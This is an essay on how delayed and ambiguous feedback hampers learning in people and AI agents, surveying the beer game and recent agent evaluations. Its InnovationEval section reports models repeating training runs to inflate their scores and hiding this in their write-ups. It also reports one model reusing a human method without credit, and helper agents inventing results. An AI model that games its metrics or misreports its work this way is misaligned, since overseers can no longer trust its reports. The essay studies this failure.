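In the beer distribution game, which Sterman analysed in 1989, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders from the next, and the goods take several weeks to arrive. Customer demand rises only once, from four cases a week to eight. Orders still swing widely, and the teams Sterman studied had average costs about ten times those of a good ordering rule.

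Players tend to react to the shortage they can see and forget the beer already on its way. Suppose a shop with no stock receives 4 cases a week for four weeks while customers want 8. The shortage grows from 4 cases to 8, 12 and then 16. If the owner orders enough extra each week to cover the whole shortage, without subtracting the extra cases already on order, the extra orders total 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 = 40 cases for a shortage of 16.

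Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, used a simpler game in which one person managed the capital equipment sector of an economy. Each turn represented two years, and the player decided only how much capital to order. Players still created booms and slumps, so the swings don't depend on confusion between team members.

Many beer game players blame erratic customers, although demand changed only once. In 1988, Barbara Levitt and James March called this kind of error *superstitious learning*, in which people feel they have learned from experience but are wrong about what caused the result. If a company reorganises just before its market booms, its managers may credit the reorganisation, do it again, and become more confident with every good year.

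Learners can also go wrong by avoiding an option too soon. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and March called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose a new supplier delivers on time in 60% of cases and the old one in 50%. If companies try the new supplier once and drop it after a late delivery, 40% of them will reject the better supplier for good. They won't collect the data that would change their minds, whereas companies whose first delivery was on time will keep using the new supplier and correct their opinion of it if it was too high.

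Delay makes this worse. If a project costs money for two years before it earns any, it looks bad to everyone who tries it for only one year, even the lucky ones.

*Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* cites experiments in which people continued to struggle with delayed results even when they had practice, complete information about how the task worked, or high pay for good performance.

### When experience produces expertise

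Some people do develop reliable judgment. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* when feedback is prompt, accurate and plentiful, and *wicked* when it is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Each correct prediction made him more confident in his method.

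In a 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast politics many years ahead usually don't.

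Better feedback can't create the regular patterns that expertise requires. If the same decision succeeds in one decade and fails in the next for reasons nobody can observe, people won't become experts even when they get prompt and accurate results. Poor performance in such an environment is evidence of unpredictability as much as of bad feedback.

Chess also shows that people can become experts despite delayed feedback. The result comes only after dozens of moves, but a player can play thousands of games under the same rules. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* likens chess to drug development, which takes about ten years from conception to market, because both require a long sequence of actions before the result is known. But a drug developer may see only a few final results in a career.

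Intuition can still help when information is poor. *The Contributions*, an editors' summary of a special issue of *Organization Science*, describes an experiment by Alves and colleagues in which pairs of managers developed routines for a game whose conditions then changed abruptly. Intuitive thinking led to faster and more efficient responses than careful reflection, especially when the situation was highly ambiguous. This result concerns quick adaptation in a game and doesn't show that intuitive forecasts are accurate in a wicked environment.

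A small amount of outside advice can leave a learner worse off than experience alone. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* describes a simulated learner that searches a network of 64 positions for the one that gives a reward. The learner practises for 99 rounds, and the researchers count its steps in the hundredth. It took an average of 6.6 steps without advice and 199.5 with correct advice at just one position. Advice helped only when it covered at least 24 positions.

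The learner went wrong because the model gives a position with advice the same value as the final reward, which is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step back to that position is worth 0.9, while the first step of a three-step route to the goal is worth at most 0.81. The learner can therefore keep returning to the advice instead of moving on. The size of the effect depends on the value assumed for advice, since a learner that lowered this value after a few detours would do better. Rewards for intermediate steps can mislead an AI agent in the same way.

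### Results that count as both success and failure

In the cases so far, everyone agreed that higher profit or lower cost was better. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that companies rarely have a single goal like this. They described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. For example, the sales department wants products made to order, while the factory wants long runs of identical ones.

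Cyert and March observed that companies often manage such conflicts without resolving them. They settle for an acceptable result on each goal and attend to different goals at different times. A company might accept special orders until the factory falls behind, then restrict them until the sales staff complain. This keeps the coalition together, but the same decision may count as a success at first and a failure a few months later.

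Even one measure can be ambiguous when people compare it with different standards. In their work on the "fog of feedback", John Joseph and Vibha Gaba studied companies that judge themselves against both their own past and their competitors. If a company's sales growth rises from 2% to 5% while its competitors grow by 12%, it has improved on its own past but fallen behind its competitors. A manager who wants to avoid blame can choose the comparison that looks better. Daniel Levinthal and Claus Rerup argue that when an organisation has several goals, its members must decide whether a result was a success before they can learn from it.

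According to *The Contributions*, Shen, Li and Tolbert found that investors put more money into companies in a new technology sector when experts agreed on how to evaluate the technology. They ran two experiments and two studies of investment records. These results show that agreement increases confidence, but not that it leads to better investments.

More frequent feedback can also change which goal people pursue. Ghosh and Wu studied a software competition in which regular coordination meetings led teams to put more weight on value and less on novelty. A company that adds weekly reviews to get feedback sooner may therefore end up with a different product.

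### Which findings should apply to AI agents

The findings from simulations are the most likely to carry over to software agents, because the simulated learners had no human weaknesses. Rahmandad's simulated organisation used the same family of algorithms that developers use to train software agents. Any agent that learns only from delayed payoffs has to try a long strategy to the end before it can value the early steps. But the growth in the number of histories should be less of a problem for language models, because they can apply what they learned in one situation to similar ones, whereas Rahmandad's organisation learned about each history separately. A model that has read about staff training doesn't have to discover from scratch that the benefits come later.

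Agents can also explore quickly when a simulator is available. A computer might simulate a few thousand quarters in minutes, but an agent running a real company would have to wait as long as a human manager. It would also face the same difficulty with misjudged delays, since even a rule with the right formula failed when it matched results with the wrong decisions. Accurate records would show when the agent acted, but not how long the effects took to appear.

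The hot stove effect should occur in training too. When an action does badly in its first few attempts, policy-gradient training makes the agent less likely to try it again, so the agent collects less evidence about it. Developers can reduce the problem by making the agent continue to explore, which is easier than persuading a company's managers to rehire a supplier who has let them down.

The errors in the beer game depend more on human attention. A simple program can add up all outstanding orders and subtract the total from the next one, so an agent with such a tool does not need to remember the beer in transit. The next section covers whether language models actually avoid the mistake.

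Agents don't seek promotion or move to another job before their projects fail, so explanations based on careers don't apply to them directly. Their developers and users can still create similar incentives. If training rewards an agent for profit at the end of a 90-day episode, the agent gains nothing from an investment that pays off on day 200. Competition could also make short-term choices sensible for a company run by agents, as it can for one run by people.

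Prior beliefs may cause more trouble for agents than for managers. Confidence in their beliefs hurt managers when the simulated company didn't work as they expected, and a language model also brings many assumptions from its training text. Managers at different companies have different experiences, but if thousands of companies used copies of one model, delayed feedback could leave them all with the same mistaken strategy and few competitors with a different one to learn from.

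Research on conflicting goals is the hardest to apply to agents. A company can alternate between goals because its departments have the power to complain, refuse and bargain. When an agent receives a single reward, whoever designed the reward has already settled the conflict. An agent that takes instructions from several departments has no standing in their negotiation. That agent could still attend to one goal at a time, as a company does, but the departments would have to decide when it should switch.

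## Tests of whether AI agents do worse when feedback is poor

If poor feedback holds agents back, they should do worse on tasks that lack a quick and reliable check. METR's update of 20 November 2026 found that they did. But the two kinds of task also differ in difficulty and in how people grade them, so this result alone doesn't show that feedback is the cause.

### METR's November update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's tests of public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. The update extends METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete half the time.

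METR rates each task by how long people take to complete it, then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The usual formula is

P = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of 40 hours and a β of 1, a model would complete 80% of ten-hour tasks and about 98% of one-hour tasks.

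The new suite adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and some more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) draws on reporting by The Information and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

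The trend in time horizons is more certain than their lengths, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

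The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. In the refitted curve, tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

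The rising trend makes it unlikely that agents fail at long tasks simply because the tasks are long. But agents can usually check their work along the way on these tasks, so the trend provides little evidence about how they perform when feedback is slow.

### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR also gave models tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The summary line of Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar, which doesn't fit METR's phrase. METR's rating is compatible with its staff's view of the designs if the bar is lower than the standard for a design that METR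 would use. In that case, models have improved a good deal in a year but haven't yet produced a design that METR's staff want.

Poor feedback could explain the weakness. An agent designing an evaluation probably gets no sign, while it works, of whether METR's staff would find the result useful, and its training probably included few rewards for designing evaluations. But the task may also be hard for people. Researchers reject many of one another's ideas, so the models' rejection rate is most informative when compared with the rate for human researchers' ideas.

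In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used similar material before, when it included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so the natural measure of a scorer is how well it agrees with human ratings. Disagreement among the raters limits how high that agreement can be. Suppose each rating is the sum of a quality that all raters perceive and an independent personal opinion, and two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.5. A scorer that perceived the shared quality perfectly would still have a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with either rater. People face the same limit, so it can't explain why models did worse than people. But people with the same background as the raters may also share some of their opinions, which would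 increase their agreement with the raters even if their judgment were no better.

There are also few of these tasks. Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that judgment tasks are much harder to study and quantify, and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

A similar weakness had appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some of METR's 38 hardest software tasks that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Even prompt feedback does not help an agent that tracks the wrong measure of success. The model also misread subtle instructions on some of the software tasks, so its lapses were not confined to open-ended work.

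### Agents on everyday office work

In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify. People disagree about how to interpret the difference.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure whether agents do worse when feedback is poor, using time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. By Faisal's account, the time horizon was about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for work inside Google. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

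Naam argues that mechanical scoring has made benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. That is plausible, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Naam estimated the longer figures from the models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than measuring them directly. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It graded the results with a rubric based on what it expects of employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026),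 tested those two models and four others. None met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

In the October round, agents generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Ambiguous feedback misled one agent, GPT-6 Astra, when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, too low, and as a result 22% of the runs returned no answer. A missing answer could mean that a model couldn't solve the problem or that it ran out of tokens, but GPT-6 Astra treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Poor judgment contributed too, because a careful researcher would have checked the settings.

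Another failure, without this kind of ambiguity, came when Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model crammed in too much information, while a staff designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. The model had to infer an unwritten standard, and it may also be bad at visual design.

Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that agents could do 65% of the work. But a standard that requires everything to be right can make a small weakness look large. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of a task's 20 criteria would meet all of them only 36% of the time.

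Epoch had also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing tasks that agents have mastered keeps the average score down. The chart result also means that an agent has reached a human standard on at least one task where quality is partly a matter of taste.

### Success on one try and success every time

An agent that succeeds on average may still be unreliable. A study at Princeton examined this by running agents on the same tasks repeatedly. Researchers use two measures, called pass@k and pass^k. The first is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

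pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8%, and the chance that all five succeed is 17%. The first figure suits a task where a checker can pick out the good attempt. The second matters more for an agent that issues refunds, because nobody reviews each refund before the customer gets the money.

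Over 24 months of model releases, the agents' accuracy rose steadily but their reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately in highly structured settings and barely at all in open-ended ones, even among the latest models.

One would expect this if reliable feedback drove the improvement, but some of Princeton's other results fit that explanation less well. An agent that is reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents also handled real technical faults well, but harmless rewording of their instructions easily disrupted some of them.

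Some of the apparent unreliability came from the tests. When the researchers used only tasks they had checked for grading errors, scores for safety and predictability improved almost everywhere. Bad grading can therefore make agents look worse than they are, apart from its effect on their training.

The study also distinguishes two ways an agent can know its limits. An agent is *calibrated* if it succeeds on 70% of the tasks about which it is 70% confident. It *discriminates* well if it is more confident about the tasks it will complete than about those it will fail. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which tasks it failed. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but their discrimination has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others. Discrimination matters most when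 there is no outside check, because only the agent's own doubts can then lead it to stop or ask for help.

### When clear scoring isn't enough, and when late success is no obstacle

Agents also fail many tasks even when a program can score the results. Agents' Last Exam consists of 1,490 code-graded workplace tasks. The leading agents completed only about a quarter of them in June 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian-language article *Учёные создали тест из 1490 рабочих задач для ИИ*. Developers have released stronger models since then, so current scores may well be higher.

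The result is weaker evidence against the role of feedback than it might seem, because examiners can score a task without the agent getting any feedback. The agent gets run-time feedback from the examiners' checks only if it can run them while it works, and training-time feedback only if developers have trained its model on similar tasks. Agents' Last Exam therefore refutes the claim that agents will soon be able to do any task a program can grade, but not the more moderate claim that feedback helps.

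Agents have succeeded in mathematics even though success there is rare and arrives late. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (*The Quantum Insider*, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. For yes-or-no questions about data, the theorem rules out a quantum computer that, on most random inputs, needs exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, certified the proof and that human experts have also worked through it.

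This system succeeded despite a long search with no guaranteed reward. False leads in mathematics waste little except computing time, and one valid proof is enough, so the relevant measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent can also check a smaller result before building on it, which shortens the wait for feedback. The proof is therefore good evidence that agents can sometimes succeed when the reward is distant, but it also supports the view that reliable checks help. One success doesn't show how many similar runs fail.

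### Other explanations for the gap

Open-ended tasks usually differ from programming tests in several ways besides feedback. This is also a problem for the research and business trials in the next two sections.

The tasks differ most obviously in difficulty. Designing an evaluation that experts want may be harder than fixing a program, even for someone who gets excellent feedback on both. Matching tasks by the time people need wouldn't remove this difference, since Fithian found that tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI. A better comparison would also match tasks by how often skilled people succeed.

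Length is harder to separate from feedback because the two interact. Suppose a task has n steps, each step has a probability e of introducing an error, and the agent catches and repairs a fraction c of its errors at once. If any remaining error ruins the result, the chance of success is

[1 − e(1 − c)]ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step and no repairs, an agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks. If better feedback lets it catch and repair nine errors in ten, the figures rise to 90% and 37%, the same improvement as making each task ten times shorter. An agent that fails a long task with poor feedback may therefore fail because of the combination, in which case the failure has no single cause.

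Training data also differs between subjects. A model might improve at judgment if developers gave it many more examples of good decisions, without scoring its attempts any better. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on programming and mathematics. This could be because answers in those subjects are easy to check, but AI companies have also deliberately targeted them. Over the same few months, developers also used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power for each answer and had them write out their reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that progress has been two to three times as fast among the resulting "reasoning" models as among other models, but it can't say how much each change contributed.

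Memory loss can look like a problem caused by delay. Suppose an agent changes a price on Monday and sees the effect on Friday, after its harness has summarized the week's work. If the summary leaves out the price change, the agent can't connect the two. A complete, searchable log would fix this without making the result arrive sooner, so comparing the agent's performance with and without one would show how much of the trouble comes from memory.

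Human graders may also apply stricter standards than programs do. A test suite passes ugly code if it works, while an editor may return an accurate report because it rambles. If agents' code also had to satisfy the people who would maintain it, their programming scores would probably fall, and some of the gap between verifiable and open-ended work would disappear. That part of the gap would come from more lenient grading, not from agents working better when feedback is clear.

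### Experiments that change the feedback and keep the task

The cleanest test would give the same model the same task and change only the delay, noise or clarity of its feedback. Very few experiments on language models do this, and those described so far vary noise or clarity, not delay. In one, reversing a fifth of the test results during training barely lowered a small model's final score. In another, telling models which moves a checker would accept raised their success in text games by more than 40 percentage points.

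The beer distribution game is an obvious place to look for evidence on delay, because delays in orders and shipments make it hard. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models, like human players, made the mistake of not fully counting goods already on their way.

However, a better model helps a great deal even when the rules of the game stay the same. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent run each of the game's four companies. Many older models ran up costs about ten times those of human teams. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and Qwen-3 4B, a small model trained to reason before it answers, cut them by at least another 65%. Feedback was equally slow for every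 model, so the older models' own limitations caused much of their trouble.

With the best set-up, agents' costs were up to 80% lower than those of teams drawn from more than 100 students. This set-up included carefully written instructions, limits on orders and a central system that shared data among the companies. In the classic game, players can't communicate and only the retailer sees customer demand, so some of the saving may come from better information rather than better decisions.

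Delay still made small errors grow. Even when customer demand was identical in every run, the agents' orders varied between runs. An unusual order changed later stocks, backlogs and shipments, which changed later orders, so the differences grew over time and were larger closer to the factory. Sampling several answers for each decision did not remove the instability. A budget that prevented panic buying helped. Where feedback on the whole chain was available, training the agents with GRPO to reduce the chain's total cost helped most. This is direct evidence that good feedback during training can improve decisions even when feedback at run time remains slow. Such training was possible because the game runs on a computer, so it didn't require waiting weeks for a delivery.

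The instability also means that experiments on delay need many games. Among the older models, total costs in identical games varied by between 13% and 46% of the average. If these figures are standard deviations, then by the sample-size rule used earlier for credit assignment, n = 8σ²/δ², detecting a 10% change in cost would take about 14 games per condition with the steadiest model and about 170 with the least steady. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a pilot in which a fire stops a supplier's production for three periods, ran three games per condition with each of three models. The results differed so much between games that a pilot this small can measure only very large effects.

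Joo and colleagues came closer to a controlled test of ambiguous information. In their version of the game, goods move from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, then to a wholesaler and then to a retailer. A typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. In one condition, the agents learn of the closure on day 16. In the other, they also get a warning of the 50% chance on day 11 and an update on day 15 that changes it to 70% or 30%. Both conditions have the same storm, delays and customers.

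The importer in this game can handle the delay well with a simple rule. An order takes four days to arrive and customers buy four units a day on average, so the importer needs about 16 units in stock or on the way, plus a safety margin of four. Each day it adds up its stock and the goods in transit, subtracts unfilled customer orders, and orders enough to bring the total back to 20. A three-day closure would leave it about 12 units short, so a warning of a 50% chance of closure justifies raising the target by about six.

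The agents reacted far more strongly, ordering up to about four times as many extra units as a chain that followed this rule. Most stocked up even at the retailer and wholesaler, which the port doesn't supply directly. Orders placed after day 12 couldn't reach the importer before the closure. The warning lowered costs for the best of the simple rules but raised average costs for agents built on all four models tested, and the increase was statistically significant for two. Even when the port did close, the warning produced no measurable saving for any of the agents.

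A warning isn't quite feedback, because it describes a future event rather than the result of an action. But the experiment shows that accurate information about an uncertain event can make agents do worse when they overreact to it. The information was good enough, since the agents knew the probabilities and the simple rule used the same warnings profitably. Every order took the same time to arrive in both conditions, so the experiment can't show how much the delay itself hurt performance.

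## Research work, from engineering to choosing what to study

Different steps of a research project get very different feedback. Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model learns more from a small amount of carefully filtered text than from a large amount of raw text. If the filtering program has a bug, it may crash within seconds. Once the program works, the team can train a model on the filtered text and find out an hour later how well it predicts new text. This score is clear, although it would change a little if the team retrained the model.

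Feedback on the team's choices is worse. Each experiment shows how well one filter worked, but not whether a different experiment would have taught the team more. The team must also decide when its evidence is good enough to publish, and expert reviewers often disagree about that. The team may not find out for years whether the question was worth asking, because that depends on what other researchers do with the answer.

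If poor feedback is what holds agents back, they should be best at running code and improving a fixed measure, worse at choosing experiments, and worst at choosing questions and judging answers. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected something like this: they thought AI would automate engineering more easily than coming up with ideas. Epoch AI has since divided an AI company's research work into more than sixty tasks and rated, from 0 to 5, how far it thinks current AI automates each one.

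People also find the later steps harder, however, so the order alone can't show that feedback is the cause.

### Choosing experiments with a score to follow

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments when they can see a score. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU) and reports the score. The model then proposes another experiment, and this repeats until the run has used 40 hours of GPU time or lasted five days. The eight tasks cover work such as selecting training text and modelling human preferences. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes.

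Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had the same coding agent and budgets but no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main result is a *compute multiplier*, the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of GPU time and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2.

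Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was more efficient than the best experts, but by an uncertain amount. It cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The best models' multiplier, which measures how soon a model matches the expert, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends can differ because the multiplier doesn't measure how far a model goes beyond the expert's result.

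Even with clear scores, the models handled random variation badly. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether its result would hold.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the human submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published methods and 8% altered one. The tasks may not have called for invention, or may have left too little time for it.

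A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment, so better prediction can make up for some missing or slow feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test. The best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the limit that random variation sets on accuracy.

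### What happened when the score was hidden

Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the tasks without the score. The model was told that a hidden test would decide its result, but not how the test worked, and it had no validation data to practise on. This comes close to changing only the feedback while keeping the task the same, which most research on agents doesn't do.

| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without it |
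|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both models lost half or more of their efficiency, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Hiding the scoring method also made the goal vaguer, so the drop doesn't come only from a lack of feedback along the way. The experts never attempted this version, so people might have lost just as much.

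The difference between the models was larger than the effect of having the score. Opus 5.0 without the score was nearly four times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with it, perhaps partly because the newer model was better at making its own feedback. Both models built substitute tests in almost every run, but Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

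### Inventing a method

In InnovationEval, Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method and compared the result with a recent human invention. In the first round, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned to predict text. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The human technique, which neither model had seen, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

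GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after a similar amount of training time, excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. On a generous reading, the figure was 35%, but Sol's method slowed training considerably. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' records show that they knew repeating runs would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, while Sol's left them out. A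 person would have had to check the work in detail to discover that the methods did little.

The agents had a numerical measure to improve, so unclear feedback can't fully explain their results. Carrying out a good idea was also difficult. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to remember the human technique from their training data but still fell short of its results. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the technique, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments.

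The comparison is demanding, though, because Epoch AI chose a technique that had already succeeded. Many human researchers with the same goal and the same 3,000 hours might also fail to match it. TasteVal compared models with experts working within the same limits as the models, which helps explain why its results look so much better for AI.

### Open-ended projects graded by experts

TasteVal and InnovationEval both gave agents a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues set no such target in their *shadow evaluation*, which asks agents to answer the central question of an unpublished paper and has the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. The method also avoids blind peer review, which is inconsistent and doesn't reveal how many other AI-written papers a developer submitted without success.

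The first paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The second was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and full web access. Its goal was to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

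The graders rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data, to conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and to writing so dense that they struggled to find the main points. Originality scored highest, with 3 out of 4 for the personas paper and 2 out of 4 for the tables paper.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty rented computers and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both graders also found the agents' early ideas similar to their own first approaches, but the agents began to struggle when those ideas ran into difficulty.

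The agents abandoned their ideas too soon. The personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods, but it settled on the first method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small tests on artificial data. With about 110 hours left, it decided that no approach of this kind could work and set out to report this in a paper. In research, a failed test is ambiguous because the idea may be wrong or the test may be too weak, and both agents tended to assume the idea was wrong.

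### Accurate criticism that didn't help

The agents could get feedback on their drafts from several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Over about 15 rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. For example, it pointed out that although six hand-designed measures had failed, this did not prove that every such measure would fail. A human grader called the same inference "a huge leap".

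The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting. Neither agent started over with a new approach. They could have given the question to a copy of the model with no memory of the failed work, but they rarely did.

Fairly clear feedback during the run was therefore not enough, though that feedback was also flawed. The AI reviews listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, so the agents treated them all as about equally important. The reviews usually gave a "weak reject" where the experts saw no chance of acceptance. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

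The experiment also can't show that the AI reviewers were good judges. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. That reviewer would make no false positives, but it would also reject all good work, so its J would be zero. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad might allow rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Testing whether a reviewer can do this would require good papers as well as bad ones.

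Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes:

- The agents misjudged what counts as publishable research.
- They responded to problems in their research design without creativity.
- They didn't backtrack from dead ends.
- They managed their time and money badly.
- They lost track of their instructions as the work went on.

The last two are hard to blame on feedback. The agents could check their remaining budget at any moment, yet both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. They could also count pages, but both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit and would have been rejected without review. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how much work fits into an hour, and so greatly underestimate how much an agent can do in that time.

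The first three failures may come from training rather than from a lack of information during the task. A model that has rarely been rewarded for abandoning a failing plan may persist with one even when a reviewer gives it good reason to stop. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the team disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgment or the ability to let go of an idea.

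The agents were more honest than those in InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

### How far the shadow evaluations can be trusted

The biggest limitation of Kirgis and colleagues' study is its small size. It covered two questions in five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged weak negative results.

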